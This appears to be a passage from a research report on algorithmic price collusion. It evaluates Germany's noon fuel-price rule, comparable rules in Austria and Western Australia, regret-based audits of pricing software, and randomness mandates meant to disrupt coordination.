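The rule took effect at every German station on the same day, so the team had no untreated stations to compare with. They had to assume that without the rule, margins would have continued on their earlier trend, even though it was the second month of a war that had disrupted the oil market. This is plausible for petrol, because margins had stayed within about 2 cents of a steady level in the preceding two weeks. But diesel margins had swung between 15 cents below and 5 cents above their level on 31 March, so a trend fitted to them predicts little.

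Easter is a second difficulty, because many people travel then and margins may rise anyway. Good Friday fell on 3 April and Easter Monday on 6 April, right after the rule began. The team included holidays in the calculation and attributed the weakening after the first week to the end of the Easter traffic. But with only one Easter in the data, the effect of the rule is hard to separate from that of the holiday. The 424,000 petrol observations also come from just 29 days, and a shock to all stations on one day affects all of that day's observations. The team widened its margins of error to allow for this, but no statistical correction can make up for having data from only one April.

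Sudden falls in wholesale prices can also distort estimates of a rule's effect. Pump prices take time to follow, so margins rise for a while under any rule. The federal government, answering questions in the Bundestag, said the gap between pump and wholesale prices rose on 1 April, fell, peaked again on 8 April, and then dropped to about its level in late March. That pattern is hard to reconcile with an effect that settled at nearly 6 cents. Differences in the fuel studied or the wholesale price used may explain part of the disagreement.

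A later working paper, *Bayesian Causal Estimation of Germany's Recent Fuel Price Policy*, uses a different statistical model, which estimates the rule's effect by comparing actual prices with a forecast of prices without the rule. It also finds no discernible effect on diesel and puts the increase for petrol at nearly 5 cents. If that figure includes the 19% value-added tax, it corresponds to about 4 cents of margin, somewhat less than ZEW found. Both methods find that petrol prices rose in April, but they do not independently confirm that the rule was the cause, because both rely on data from the same month of the same crisis.

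### From spring to the December price cap

Fuel stations broke the rule thousands of times. Pforzheimer Zeitung's *Kritik an Spritpreisregel* (2026) reports that the German cartel office found serious breaches in the first weeks, as well as technical errors and price increases made only a few minutes after noon.

In July, the cartel office's quarterly report, *Weitergabe der Energiesteuersenkung* (2026), noted far fewer price fluctuations, though the remaining ones were larger. By September, the day's highest and lowest diesel prices were 17 cents apart, more than before the rule, according to ADAC, Germany's main motoring association. DICE's director, Justus Haucap, put the number of price changes at eight a day. He warned that this does not show whether drivers pay less, because that depends on when they buy and how much. He said some stations had changed their opening hours because they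 could no longer earn such large margins at night.

Independent stations' margins rose the most in ZEW's estimates, but just over two thirds of respondents to an August survey by their trade association favoured abolishing the rule completely, as dpa-AFX's *Freie Tankstellen fordern Ende der 12-Uhr-Regel* (2026) reports. These findings are compatible because ZEW averaged the prices that stations posted without weighting them by litres sold. A station gains little from a high margin at 1 pm if its customers wait until morning.

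In September, the northern state of Schleswig-Holstein asked the Bundesrat, the chamber that represents the states, to consider abolishing the rule. The state's transport minister, Claus Ruhe Madsen, said the rule had brought no noticeable relief and that stations used the noon increase to build a buffer for the rest of the day. ADAC also called for abolition, and Bavaria's premier, Markus Söder, questioned the rule, according to *Bezahlbarer Sprit*.

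The rule was still in force on 2 December, when the cabinet approved a cap on fuel prices (Bukold, 2026, *Kabinettsbeschluss*). If parliament agrees, the database unit will calculate a national maximum price every working day from wholesale prices, a fixed margin (15.3 cents per litre for standard petrol) and value-added tax. Each maximum will apply from noon the next day, probably starting on 6 January 2027. The cap is due to end on 31 March, but the government can extend it until the end of 2027. Economists doubt that the cap will help much (Koch, 2026, *Spritpreisdeckel verabschiedet*). Bukold expects it to limit the noon increase on many days, and expects the oil industry to respond quickly by cutting prices more slowly in the afternoon. Comparing only noon prices would then overstate drivers' savings.

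Other policies complicate the evaluation that the economics ministry must give parliament after the noon rule's first year. A fuel tax discount of 16.7 cents per litre began four weeks after the rule, and the planned cap would cover most of the last three months of that year. Outside April, the ministry will find few periods in which the noon rule was the only new policy.

### Austria: the same rule since 2011

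Since January 2011, Austria has allowed petrol stations to raise fuel prices only once a day, at noon. Becker, Pfeifer and Schweikert (2021) estimated the rule's effect by comparing Austrian prices with a combination of other countries' prices, weighted to match Austria's before the rule. They found that prices fell, though the effect was much weaker for diesel than for petrol. ZEW nevertheless counts this study, along with Fasoula and Schweikert (2020), as evidence of no clear effect on average prices.

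There is no sign in Austria of a petrol price increase like Germany's. The difference might arise because Austria lists only the cheapest stations, or because conditions in April 2026 were unusual. The German increase may also have been temporary, in which case it would disappear in data covering several years. Pricing software could also contribute, since it became widely available to German stations six years after Austria's rule began, but no study has tested this.

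### Western Australia: a slow lesson in coordination

Western Australia's rule is stricter. Since 2001, petrol stations have had to report their next day's prices to the state government by the afternoon. The government publishes them, and each station must charge its reported price for 24 hours, with no increases and no cuts. A station that undercuts its rivals on Tuesday keeps its advantage all day because they cannot respond before Wednesday.

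*Learning to Coordinate* (Byrne and de Roos, 2019) follows every petrol station in Perth, Western Australia, for 15 years. For much of that time, the chains did not reliably coordinate their price increases. Then BP, one of the largest, began raising its prices on Thursdays. The other chains learned to follow, and between increases all of them cut prices in small, regular steps. The change took about three years, and margins rose. The chains apparently needed no agreement, because they could see BP's published prices and its fixed schedule was easy to copy.

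The change in Perth happened roughly a decade after the rule began, whereas the German studies cover only a few weeks. Firms in Perth coordinated even though they had to wait a day to retaliate, which the frozen price calculation would suggest is possible for patient firms. But the timing rule did not necessarily cause the coordination, since prices were also public a day in advance.

German law has set noon as the time for price increases from the beginning, so stations don't have to discover a shared day or hour. They or their software only have to learn how far to raise the price then and how slowly to lower it afterwards.

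### Delaying the response to a price cut

Germany restricts price increases but still allows the quick cuts that punish undercutting. A mandatory time lag would make sellers wait before responding with such cuts. In *Limiting Algorithmic Coordination* (2023), legal scholar Michal Gal proposes a targeted version in which an authority would freeze one competitor's price while the others remained free to change theirs.

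Suppose both sellers in the two-seller market charge 1.925 and the authority freezes seller 2's price. Seller 1 can now cut its price to 1.662 and earn the extra profit in every round of the freeze, at seller 2's expense. Buyers benefit immediately from the lower price. If seller 1 uses a Q-learning program that tries the lower price often enough, the program's estimate of the value of undercutting will rise, perhaps for the first time, because seller 2 doesn't punish the cut as it usually would.

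When the freeze ends, the program has to re-learn. If seller 2 goes back to punishing price cuts, the value of undercutting falls again, and prices may return to their old level. A patient seller that anticipates this might not cut its price at all. A measurement during the freeze would show how one program behaves against a rival that cannot respond, but little about prices afterwards.

Firms might also adapt to the prospect of a freeze. A seller that fears being stuck at a high price has a reason to charge less beforehand, which would help buyers. But a seller that knows its price will be frozen while its rival's can still change is like the slow firm in Brown and MacKay's model, so both sellers might charge more than the competitive price. The authority might avoid this by making it hard to predict which seller's price it will freeze and when. It would also have to decide what happens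 if that seller's costs rise during the freeze.

### What it would take to measure re-learning

None of these studies isolates re-learning by algorithms. The German ones end within weeks and don't identify which stations used software. The Austrian and Australian ones cover longer periods, but they measure how whole markets responded, including managers, drivers and new competitors.

Pricing algorithms may also re-learn more slowly under the noon rule. A station that used to raise its price seven or eight times a day could collect the results of 1,000 increases in about four and a half months. With one increase a day, it needs almost three years. A vendor that pools data from many stations could learn much faster, and so could software trained in a simulation that includes the rule.

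To detect re-learning in the data, researchers would need to know which program each station uses and when its vendor or owner changed the settings. They would also need hourly sales to calculate the average price that drivers pay. An experiment would be the most informative addition. In some randomly chosen towns, the software would keep learning under the rule. In the others, stations would use copies saved just before the rule began, which would stay within the limit on increases but no longer update. The war, the holidays and the taxes would affect both groups, so any difference in margins that developed between them would come from learning. The experiment would have to assign whole towns rather than single stations, because otherwise a station with a frozen program would face rivals whose programs were still adapting to it.

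Germany can no longer get copies of pricing programs from March 2026 unless vendors kept them. If it abolishes its limit on price increases, it could do so in some states before others and ask vendors to save copies of their programs beforehand. That would show how the software adapts when a limit ends, which may differ from how it adapts when one begins.

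## Can an audit show whether an algorithm is colluding?

A regulator with a saved copy of a pricing program can rerun it, but still has to decide whether the program is colluding. The regulator can read the code, let the program compete in a simulated market, or examine the prices and sales from when the firm used it. Code and simulations become less informative as a program keeps learning. Records of real prices stay relevant, but auditing them requires a lot of data and a good estimate of the seller's costs. Such an audit can also clear one seller in a market where prices are far too high.

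### Reading the code

Harrington's proposal to ban certain pricing rules assumes that experts can find those rules in a program. They often can when a person wrote the rules, but the code of a learning program describes only how it learns, and the same code can lead to high or competitive prices. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) adds that inspection requires expensive expert work and can expose trade secrets, and that the code of a deep neural network reveals little about its behaviour.

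A Q-learning program, unlike a neural network or language model, stores what it has learned in a table. In the market that Calvano and colleagues simulated, an expert could look up the program's response to each of the 225 possible pairs of prices from the previous round. If the program remembered ten rounds instead of one, there would be about 3 × 10²³ possible price histories, far too many to check.

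In a 2020 article in *Science*, Calvano and co-authors suggested that competition authorities test pricing algorithms in the laboratory before approving them, and that the law prohibit the parts of the code that lead to coordination. Gal sees the appeal of acting before a firm uses the program, but doubts that authorities could isolate those parts in a deep learning system. Authorities would also have to decide how much weight a program may give to rivals' prices, and economic theory offers no good answer. Setting that weight to zero would not rule out high prices, because programs that ignore their rivals can also arrive at them.

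### Testing the program in a simulated market

An authority can test a pricing program in a laboratory without understanding its code. The authority lets the program learn in a simulated market, forces a price cut, and watches the response, as Calvano and colleagues did.

The test result depends heavily on the simulated market. In their experiments, profits were lower with more sellers and dropped sharply when trained programs first met unfamiliar rivals. A program could therefore fail the test but do no harm in the firm's actual market, or pass and then collude there. Gal considers the choice of market conditions a significant problem for any approval scheme. Because results also vary between runs, the authority would need many runs and would learn only how often the program colludes.

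Real pricing software uses far more data than two past prices, and testers can try only a tiny fraction of possible inputs. Hartline and colleagues cite the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's observation that testing can reveal a program's bugs but never prove that it has none. They also mention the Volkswagen emissions scandal as a warning that a product may behave differently in an official test than in use.

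Even a perfect test would cover only the version the authority tested, and further learning can soon change how the program behaves. The authority could approve a program without its learned table, but it would be approving a learning method whose results it could not predict. If it approved the table too, it would have to repeat the test whenever the table changed significantly.

### What no general test can decide

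Gata (2019), in *Controlling Algorithmic Collusion*, raises a more basic objection from the theory of computation. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop or run for ever. This limits what an authority can find out in advance.

No checker can correctly determine, for every pricing program, whether it would ever start to collude. Suppose an authority had such a checker and used it on a program that prices competitively while it works on some unrelated calculation, and begins to collude only if that calculation ends. The checker's result would also show whether the calculation ends. The authority could do this with any calculation and so solve the halting problem, which Turing proved impossible.

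The proof rules out a test that works for every program, but an authority can still check particular kinds. A program with a fixed table of 225 rows has a limited number of possible behaviours, and a computer can go through all of them. An authority could also require a firm to supply a mathematical proof that its program meets a stated condition, and refuse programs without one. This would exclude many harmless programs, and someone would still have to write a condition that separates collusion from competition.

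### Measuring regret

Hartline and colleagues propose auditing the seller's prices and sales instead of its program. They would test whether the seller chose prices that were good for itself, given what its rivals were charging. By this test, a seller was not competing if it could repeatedly have earned more by undercutting its rivals.

Let pₜ be the seller's price in round t, and xₜ(p) the amount it would have sold at some other price p if its rivals' prices had stayed as they were. With a cost of c per unit, its profit at price p would have been

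uₜ(p) = (p − c) × xₜ(p)

This gives a formula for regret against the best single price:

single-price regret = max over p of the average of [ uₜ(p) − uₜ(pₜ) ]

Calibrated regret is another name for swap regret. Here σ is the rule that replaces each price the seller charged:

calibrated regret = max over σ of the average of [ uₜ(σ(pₜ)) − uₜ(pₜ) ]

For example, suppose the two sellers in the simulated market both charged 1.925 in half of the rounds and 1.473 in the other half. To keep the example small, the sellers could choose only 1.473, 1.662 or 1.925.

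| What seller 1 might have charged | Average profit |
|---|---|
| Its actual prices | 0.2802 |
| Always 1.473 | 0.2955 |
| Always 1.662 | 0.3035 |
| Always 1.925 | 0.2277 |
| 1.662 instead of 1.925, and 1.473 as before | 0.3173 |

Its single-price regret is 0.3035 − 0.2802 = 0.0233, and its calibrated regret is 0.3173 − 0.2802 = 0.0371.

Both measures hold the rival's prices fixed, so they leave out retaliation. A seller that stays at 1.925 because it expects a price war may be acting sensibly, but it still has regret. So does a seller that stays there because its outdated estimates don't reflect the profit from undercutting. The auditor therefore doesn't have to settle the dispute over whether Q-learning programs punish price cuts or just learn badly.

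### Why single-price regret is not enough

An audit must not penalise sellers for reacting to the same events. Hotels in a business district all charge more on weekdays, when demand is higher, and Hartline and colleagues argue that this is not collusion. An audit based on calibrated regret would not penalise a hotel for this if the weekday price was the best one for weekdays, because replacing it would not have raised profit.

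Single-price regret can miss collusion when a seller has information of this kind. In an example from the same paper, each buyer's valuations of two products are independent and equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The sellers' costs are 0.1 and 0.2, and their competitive prices are about 0.50 and 0.55. Seller 2 always charges 0.66. Seller 1 can recognise buyers who value both products at no more than 0.5, and it charges them 0.30 and everyone else 0.66.

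Seller 1 earns about 0.178 per buyer this way. The best single price would have earned it 0.177, so it has no single-price regret even though it isn't competing with seller 2 for the buyers who value the products most. But charging 0.60 whenever it charged 0.66 would have earned it about 0.013 more per buyer, and calibrated regret includes that gain.

### When both sellers pass

If neither seller has any calibrated regret, neither can be charging much more than the competitive price. Suppose 1.925 is the highest price that either of them charges in the simulated market. Against a rival at 1.925, the most profitable price is 1.662, and against a cheaper rival it is lower still. A seller that charged 1.925 would have earned more at 1.662 in every such round, so it has regret. Without regret, then, the highest price can be no more than 1.662. The same argument lowers that limit to 1.555, then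 1.508, and so on down to 1.473.

In practice an audit must allow some regret, because even a good program makes mistakes while it learns, but the allowance has to be very small. The table shows each seller's calibrated regret when both charge the same steady price and could have charged any other.

| Price both sellers charge | Profit gain | Calibrated regret |
|---|---|---|
| 1.473 | 0% | 0 |
| 1.60 | 43% | 0.005 |
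| 1.70 | 71% | 0.017 |
| 1.925 | 100% | 0.074 |

Sellers can capture 43% of the gain from monopoly pricing with a regret of 0.005, about 2% of their profit. Undercutting gains little at that price because it is already close to the best response. A regulator that set the regret limit at 0.03 would catch full monopoly pricing but miss a steady price of 1.70.

### What the seller must record

The auditor cannot observe what a seller would have sold at prices it didn't charge. Hartline and colleagues solve this by requiring some variation in prices. In every round, the seller records the probability that its program would choose each price, the price the program drew, and the amount sold. The seller can use cryptography to convince the auditor that the program drew the price at random with those probabilities.

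The auditor then gives more weight to prices that the seller charged rarely. Suppose the program chose 1.662 with a probability of 2% in each of 1,000 rounds, so that it charged this price about 20 times and sold to 62% of buyers each time. The auditor multiplies those sales by 50, counts zero for the other 980 rounds, and takes the average:

(20 × 0.62 × 50) ÷ 1,000 = 0.62

This estimates what the seller would have sold if it had charged 1.662 throughout. It works even if demand or the rival's prices changed between rounds, because the program picked the 20 rounds at random. If a manager had tried 1.662 only on quiet days, the estimate would be too low.

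A seller that always charges the same price provides no such evidence. Hartline and colleagues therefore suggest generating it by adding small random changes to the prices of any program that doesn't vary them enough. The randomness might also disrupt coordination directly. It costs the seller some profit and adds to its regret.

### How much data is enough?

Hartline and colleagues prove that the audit is reliable after a number of rounds T equal to

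T = 2 × ln(2k² ÷ α) × (k × p̄ ÷ r)² × (1/m + 1)²

Here k is the number of possible prices, p̄ is the highest possible price, r is the regret limit, and m is the smallest probability with which the seller charges any price. A seller with regret below r then passes with probability at least 1 − α, and a seller with regret above 2r fails with probability at least 1 − α.

The simulated market has 15 prices, the highest about 1.97. To ensure that a seller with a regret of 0.017 fails, the limit has to be 0.0085. If the program charges every price at least 1% of the time and the auditor accepts a 5% chance of error, the formula gives about 2.2 trillion rounds, or 71,000 years at one price a second.

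The formula guarantees reliability in the worst case, so a useful audit may need far less data. If the seller charges 1.662 in 1% of rounds and its sales at that price are steady, a million rounds are enough to estimate its profit at that price with a standard error of about 0.004. At one price a minute, that takes nearly two years. But an audit has to compare every price with every other, so it would need more data than this.

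More price variation would shorten the audit, but it would also make competitive sellers look worse. If a competitive seller picks a random price 15% of the time, so that each price comes up at least 1% of the time, its regret is already about 0.007, close to the limit of 0.0085.

### The 2025 refinement

The 2024 version required the seller to give every possible price some chance of being chosen in every round. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) drops this requirement because sellers may have good reasons to avoid certain prices. For instance, a shop may want to charge 2.99 and never 3.00.

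For a price the seller never tried, the refined audit uses the highest sales consistent with the data. The only assumption about demand is that raising the price never increases sales, so sales at an untried price can be no higher than at the next lower price the seller tried. The team calls the resulting figure pessimistic regret. They prove that a more lenient audit could not reliably fail sellers with lasting regret.

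The refinement helps sellers that skip a few prices, but not those that hardly vary them. Suppose both sellers in the simulated market always charge the competitive price of 1.473. From one seller's records, the auditor can't rule out that it would have sold just as much at 1.97, for a profit of 0.457 instead of 0.223. Its pessimistic regret is therefore 0.234, three times the true regret of a seller at the monopoly price. The seller would fail the audit because its records contain too little evidence, even though it prices competitively.

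The 2025 paper also strengthens the case for calibrated regret. When neither seller has private information, both can have vanishing single-price regret while charging above the competitive price in a fixed share of rounds.

### When the regulator does not know the seller's costs

Regret depends on costs, which regulators seldom know exactly. The auditor therefore considers a range of possible costs and uses the one that gives the seller the least regret. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* defends this choice by arguing that judges are reluctant to rule on what a seller was thinking. But high costs justify high prices, so a wide range can make collusive prices look competitive.

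Hartline and colleagues demonstrated this with Q-learning programs that had no memory of past prices. The sellers' costs were again 0.1 and 0.2, and each could choose from 19 prices between 0.05 and 0.95. The programs explored 1% of the time for a million rounds, and the team repeated the experiment 100 times. In most runs, the sellers settled at 0.60 and 0.65, above the competitive prices of 0.50 and 0.55.

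The audit estimated a regret of about 0.012 using seller 1's true cost of 0.1, but only about 0.003 using an assumed cost of 0.3. If the limit were 0.006, the seller would fail at the true cost and pass at the assumed one. The estimate changes because a seller's best price depends on its cost. Against a rival charging 0.65, a seller with a cost of 0.1 does best at about 0.52, while one with a cost of 0.25 does best at 0.59. A price of 0.60 is therefore almost exactly what an honest seller with the higher cost would charge.

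The comparison leaves out the error margin that the full audit adds to its estimate. With a 5% chance of error, that margin is about 150 after a million rounds by the paper's formula, more than ten thousand times the regret at issue. Every seller would therefore fail the full audit, whatever the seller's costs. The experiment is good evidence that uncertain costs can hide high prices, but it does not demonstrate an audit that would work on a million rounds of data.

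Smaller errors about costs matter too. In the market that Calvano and colleagues simulated, the true cost is 1. If the auditor accepts any cost up to 1.1, two sellers can both charge about 1.56 without appearing to have any regret, which gives them a profit gain of roughly 31%. If the auditor accepts costs up to 1.53, even the monopoly price looks competitive.

Hartline and colleagues recommend that regulators investigate the market to narrow the range of possible costs, and suggest that suppliers of pricing software could be required to log the costs their customers enter. Logging costs would be easiest for shops that resell goods at known wholesale prices. For hotels or airlines, the cost of one more sale depends partly on the chance of selling the same room or seat later at a higher price, which an invoice doesn't show. The audit also assumes that costs stay constant, which would not be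 true of petrol.

### High prices when only one seller has low regret

A seller without regret can still charge a high price if its rival does. If seller 2 always charges 1.925, seller 1 can charge 1.662 and pass the audit. Seller 2 would earn less than under competition, so one might expect it to change its pricing soon.

*Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) shows that the second seller may have no reason to change. In the paper's main model, two sellers offer identical products that cost nothing to make, and the cheaper one gets all the buyers, who will pay up to 1. The monopoly price is 1 and the competitive price is close to 0. One seller uses any learning algorithm whose single-price regret vanishes over time. The other draws its price at random from the same distribution in every round, whatever its rival does, so it cannot threaten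 or punish that rival.

Suppose the second seller sets its price at random, with every price between 0 and 1 equally likely. At a price of p, the learning seller makes the sale whenever the random seller charges more, which happens with probability 1 − p. Its average profit is p × (1 − p), which is highest at p = 0.5, so it learns to charge 0.5 and earns 0.25 on average. The random seller makes the sale whenever its price is below 0.5, and earns 0.125 on average. Buyers pay 0.375 on average, although competition would have brought the price close to 0.

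Other distributions bring prices closer to the monopoly level. The team calculated the most profitable one for the random seller in markets with up to 200 possible prices. It puts a lot of probability on very high prices and spreads the rest over a wide range of lower ones. Each seller then earns roughly 0.37, and the average price exceeds two thirds of the monopoly price. The team has not proved that this holds for any number of prices, but has proved that both sellers earn a fixed share of the monopoly profit if the second does at least as well as it would by choosing prices uniformly at random.

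If the learning seller's calibrated regret also vanishes, neither seller can gain noticeably by switching to another algorithm. The random seller could undercut the learner today, but the learner would then lower its price. Both sellers benefit without any threat or agreement. But when both use algorithms with vanishing calibrated regret, prices become competitive.

### Certifying sellers one at a time

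The learning seller in this example would pass the audit. Hartline and colleagues point out that their audit would catch the random seller, which earned 0.125 per round against a rival charging 0.5 when it could have earned almost 0.5 by charging slightly less. The audit works only if the rule covers both sellers. A certificate for one seller, or for a software product, does not show that the market around it is competitive.

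In *Clarification of 'Algorithmic Collusion without Threats'*, Hartline (2026) replies that the outcome is non-competitive but not collusive. He argues that collusion requires at least two parties, and the learning seller has only responded to its market as any good algorithm would. But he accepts that a regulator may struggle to distinguish a rival that manipulates the market from one that sets its prices naively. To ensure competitive prices, the rule would have to cover both kinds of rival, which he thinks may be difficult in practice.

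Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* (2025) reports that Hartline would ban all pricing algorithms except those with vanishing calibrated regret. Aaron Roth, one of the researchers behind the random-seller example, has no solution. He told the magazine that "one way to have regret is just to be kind of dumb," and that this has not historically been illegal.

Roth's objection is serious for online retail, where fixed rules remain far more common than learning software. A shop that always adds 20% to its costs could fail the audit without coordinating with anyone. Hartline and colleagues reply that a profit-seeking firm has no good reason to use an algorithm that doesn't optimise, since better ones are easy to get. But small sellers may prefer a rule they understand, and people who set prices by hand would probably fail too. Exempting these sellers would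 leave the market open to the outcome that Arunachaleswaran and colleagues describe, while including them would turn a rule against collusion into a duty to maximise profit.

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) find in *Collusion with Competitive Marginals* that an audit of a single seller's record can miss dependence between sellers. Auditing every seller can still miss it if the auditor examines each one separately.

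### Auditing a program that keeps learning

Auditing a firm's records has a great advantage over examining its code or running laboratory tests. The firm can retune or replace its software halfway through the audit without invalidating the data, provided it keeps recording the probabilities. The method of Hartline and colleagues makes no assumption about how the program works, and it allows demand and rivals' prices to change from round to round.

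Passing an audit shows only that the seller competed during the period the records cover, not that its software is safe. Hartline and colleagues illustrate this with a seller that flips a coin to decide whether to run a collusive or a competitive program. If the coin selects the competitive one, the seller passes, and they prove that no audit of the records alone could reliably detect that it might have colluded. The same is true of a Q-learning program that happened to settle at competitive prices.

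The audit would therefore have to be continuous, and its result would depend on the length of the period it covers. If two sellers charge 1.925 for one month of a year and compete for the other eleven, their regret is 0.074 in that month but averages about 0.006 over the year, which is within the limit of 0.0085. Monthly audits would detect the problem, but each would have only a twelfth of the data. Where programs can re-learn in weeks, a regulator may have to choose between a period too short to give a reliable estimate and one so long that the average hides the collusion.

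An auditor evaluating a new rule would face the same difficulty, because they would need separate estimates of regret before the rule, just after it began, and after the algorithms re-learned. In a market with few price changes, such as petrol under Germany's noon rule, there might never be enough data for all three.

Continuous auditing can catch high prices that a one-time approval of a learning method can miss. Askenazi-Golan and colleagues showed that firms can tune algorithms that always end at the competitive price to get there slowly. Such a seller has regret while its price stays high, so an audit over a short enough period would catch it, but a certificate based on the algorithm's final price would not. Hartline and colleagues also discuss a proposal by Sylvain Chassang and Juan Ortner to attach a monitoring program to each pricing algorithm to ensure that the combination has low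 regret. The program would correct prices as they arise instead of judging them afterwards.

Laboratory tests remain useful after a seller has failed an audit, because high regret does not show whether the seller was colluding, learning badly or following a crude rule. The regulator could take a dated copy of the program, recreate the market from the records, and force a price cut to see whether retaliation follows. This test avoids much of the uncertainty about market conditions, because the regulator has to explain only what one version of the program did in one known market.

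The case for auditing records so far rests on proofs and simulations. Chassang and co-authors have applied a related test to real bids in procurement auctions, but neither of the two papers that develop the audit for pricing algorithms applies it to a real seller's data. Neither paper tests what happens to prices when firms know they must pass the audit and their programs learn again under that requirement.

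## Does mandated randomness stop algorithms from coordinating?

The random price changes that an audit needs might also disrupt coordination directly. Programs can keep prices high by responding to each other or by changing their prices in step, and randomness makes both harder. Researchers have suggested four ways to introduce it:

- Each seller's program changes its price at random times.
- The market data that programs receive contain random errors.
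- Each seller has to choose some of its prices at random.
- A regulator pays one seller to undercut the others for an unannounced period.

### Random update times

In most simulations, both sellers change their prices at the same moment, which competing shops rarely do. Conjeaud and colleagues tested how much this matters. In their model, each seller has its own clock that goes off at random moments. When a seller's clock goes off, that seller updates its price, and its rival does too with probability q. The sellers always move together if q is 1 and practically never if q is 0. At 0.5, half of the update moments involve both sellers, so two thirds of each seller's price changes coincide with one of its rival's.

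In a real market, q might depend on how quickly a program detects a change on its rival's website, or how often the same event, such as a surge in demand, leads both sellers to update their prices. A platform such as Amazon, through which sellers submit their prices, could set q by deciding when each change takes effect.

The team simulated the market of Calvano and colleagues with three kinds of Q-learning program.

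| What the program knows when it sets a price | Result when updates are not synchronised (q = 0) |
|---|---|
| Nothing about past prices | Profits close to the competitive level |
| Its own last price and its rival's average price since then | Profits barely above those from random pricing, with hardly any sign of punishment |
| Its own last price and its rival's current price | Profits still very high, with consistent signs of punishment |

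More synchronised updates led to more collusion, but the programs that knew their rival's current price hardly needed them.

The team measured collusion with the profit gain index and with a test of how sellers responded to a price cut. In the test, they forced one program to cut its price and recorded the next 30 prices that each seller set. They did the same with programs that had learned practically nothing. They then used a clustering method to group similar price paths, without data on which programs had been trained. A score of 1 means the groups separate trained from untrained programs perfectly, and 0 means they do no better than chance.

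A high score shows that trained programs share a distinctive response to a price cut, but den Boer and colleagues showed that such a response is not necessarily punishment. A low score could also mean that the programs punish in many different ways. The team did only ten runs per value of q for the programs with memory.

Profits "barely above random pricing" are also still well above the competitive level, because most of the available prices are higher than the competitive one. Two sellers that always choose among the available prices at random have a calculated profit gain of roughly 40–50%. Unsynchronised updates seem to have prevented punishment among the programs that knew only average prices, but did not bring their profits down to the competitive level.

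Programs without memory need to move together for a simpler reason. Suppose there are only two prices and both programs charge the low one. Their estimates of the low price's value fall until both switch to the high price at about the same time, which proves profitable. If only one program can update, it raises its price alone, earns little because its rival still charges the low price, and soon switches back.

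In one experiment with two prices and no memory, the team also changed the timing after training. The programs made 100,000 synchronised updates and then switched to fully unsynchronised ones. Throughout, they chose at random 20% of the time so that they could keep learning. They ended up charging the low price most of the time. This is direct evidence of re-learning, but it comes from the only run shown. In all the other experiments, the programs learned under the same q from the beginning, so those results show what programs learn under random timing but not whether it would lower prices that are already high.

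Random timing does little against programs that can see current prices, because it hardly delays retaliation. If sellers update once an hour on average, a seller that undercuts can expect a response in about an hour. Conjeaud and colleagues therefore suggest that platforms give sellers only statistics averaged over time, and that regulators restrict scraping, the automated collection of prices from websites. Buyers could still see current prices, so a seller could get them by posing as a buyer. Fixed update times, like those in Western Australia, synchronise sellers completely, which the team considers a reason to avoid them.

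A regulator could check a platform's records to see whether it released price changes at random. For sales outside a platform, the regulator could compare the times of sellers' price changes. If two sellers each update once an hour on average and do so independently, only about 3% of one seller's changes will fall within a minute of one of the other's. A much higher share would suggest that they respond to each other or to the same events. Random timing makes buyers wait longer for price cuts, though it also delays price increases.

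### Errors in the market data

In *Too Noisy to Collude?*, Zhang (2025) proposes adding random errors to the pooled market data that pricing programs use. The idea comes from differential privacy, a technique that uses small errors to hide individual records while keeping overall statistics accurate.

In Zhang's model, each seller knows the demand for its own product but relies on software for an estimate of its rival's. The demand formula from Wu and Zeevi's example can illustrate this:

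sales = 2.5 − own price + 0.4 × rival's price

The 2.5 is the seller's baseline demand. If each seller has an estimate of its rival's baseline, its best price is

price = (2 × own baseline + 0.4 × estimate of rival's baseline) ÷ 3.84

With correct estimates, both sellers charge the competitive price of 1.56. If an error raises one seller's estimate to 3.5, that seller expects its rival to charge more and raises its own price to 1.67.

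The sellers then coordinate by taking the higher of their two prices as a target. In each round, each seller closes a fixed share of the gap between its price and the target. Zhang derives the number of rounds after which both are very likely to be close to it:

rounds = ln(0.104 × noise × ln(1 ÷ risk) ÷ tolerance) ÷ ln(1 ÷ (1 − share))

Here "noise" is the average size of the errors, and 0.104 converts an error in the estimate into an error in the price. With noise of 1 and sellers who close 10% of the gap per round, the formula gives 33 rounds to come within 0.01 of the target with a 5% risk of failure. Doubling the noise adds only about seven rounds. At one price change every ten minutes, delaying agreement by another day would require almost four million times as much noise.

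Zhang presents the result as a minimum delay, but the proof shows only that this much time is enough for the sellers to agree, so they might agree sooner. The model has a bigger problem, because the errors themselves create the gap that the sellers have to close. If the sellers are alike, as the proof assumes, then without noise both charge the competitive price, which is also their target. With noise, the target is the higher of two prices scattered around the competitive price, so it is above that price on average, by about 0.08 when the noise is 1. Noise delays agreement in this model but also raises the price that the sellers agree on.

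These sellers never learn from their profits or punish a price cut, so the model provides no evidence on re-learning, whether the noise is there from the start or is added later. A real learning program could also reduce the errors by averaging. If each request for data comes with a new error, the average of 100 requests has a typical error only a tenth as large. Zhang emphasises that some error always remains. A supplier could slow the averaging by repeating the same error until the underlying data change.

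Noise also harms sellers that aren't colluding and their customers. Zhang's article for ProMarket illustrates far too much noise with a corner shop that charges $50 for coffee one morning and fifty cents the next. The paper therefore sets a ceiling on noise, based on how much profits and buyers' surplus may fall. In the earlier example, suppose the rule allows at most a 5% chance that either falls by more than 5%. The ceiling is then about 0.09, and the formula gives a delay of only ten rounds, or less than two hours at one price change every ten minutes.

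A regulator could easily check compliance if the software supplier kept both the true figures and the ones it released. But the rule would affect only programs that rely on the released figures. A program that reads rivals' posted prices would avoid the noise, and a regulator could hardly falsify prices that buyers need to see.

### Can sellers coordinate when they can't see clearly?

Long before pricing software, economists knew that coordination can survive noise. In *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, Green and Porter (1984) consider firms that choose how much to produce and see only the market price. A low price may mean that a rival has produced too much or that demand has fallen. The firms restrict output until the price drops below a trigger level, compete normally for a fixed time, and then restrict output again.

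A simplified version in the two-seller market shows how much noise such a scheme can tolerate. Suppose both sellers charge 1.925 and have a discount factor of 0.95. They can't see each other's prices, but both observe the same alarm, which goes off falsely in 10% of rounds. After each alarm, they charge 1.473 for a set number of rounds.

| Chance of an alarm after a real price cut | Shortest price war that deters cuts | Average profit gain |
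|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 round | 91% |
| 60% | 2 rounds | 83% |
| 30% | 6 rounds | 63% |
| 15% | None is long enough | – |

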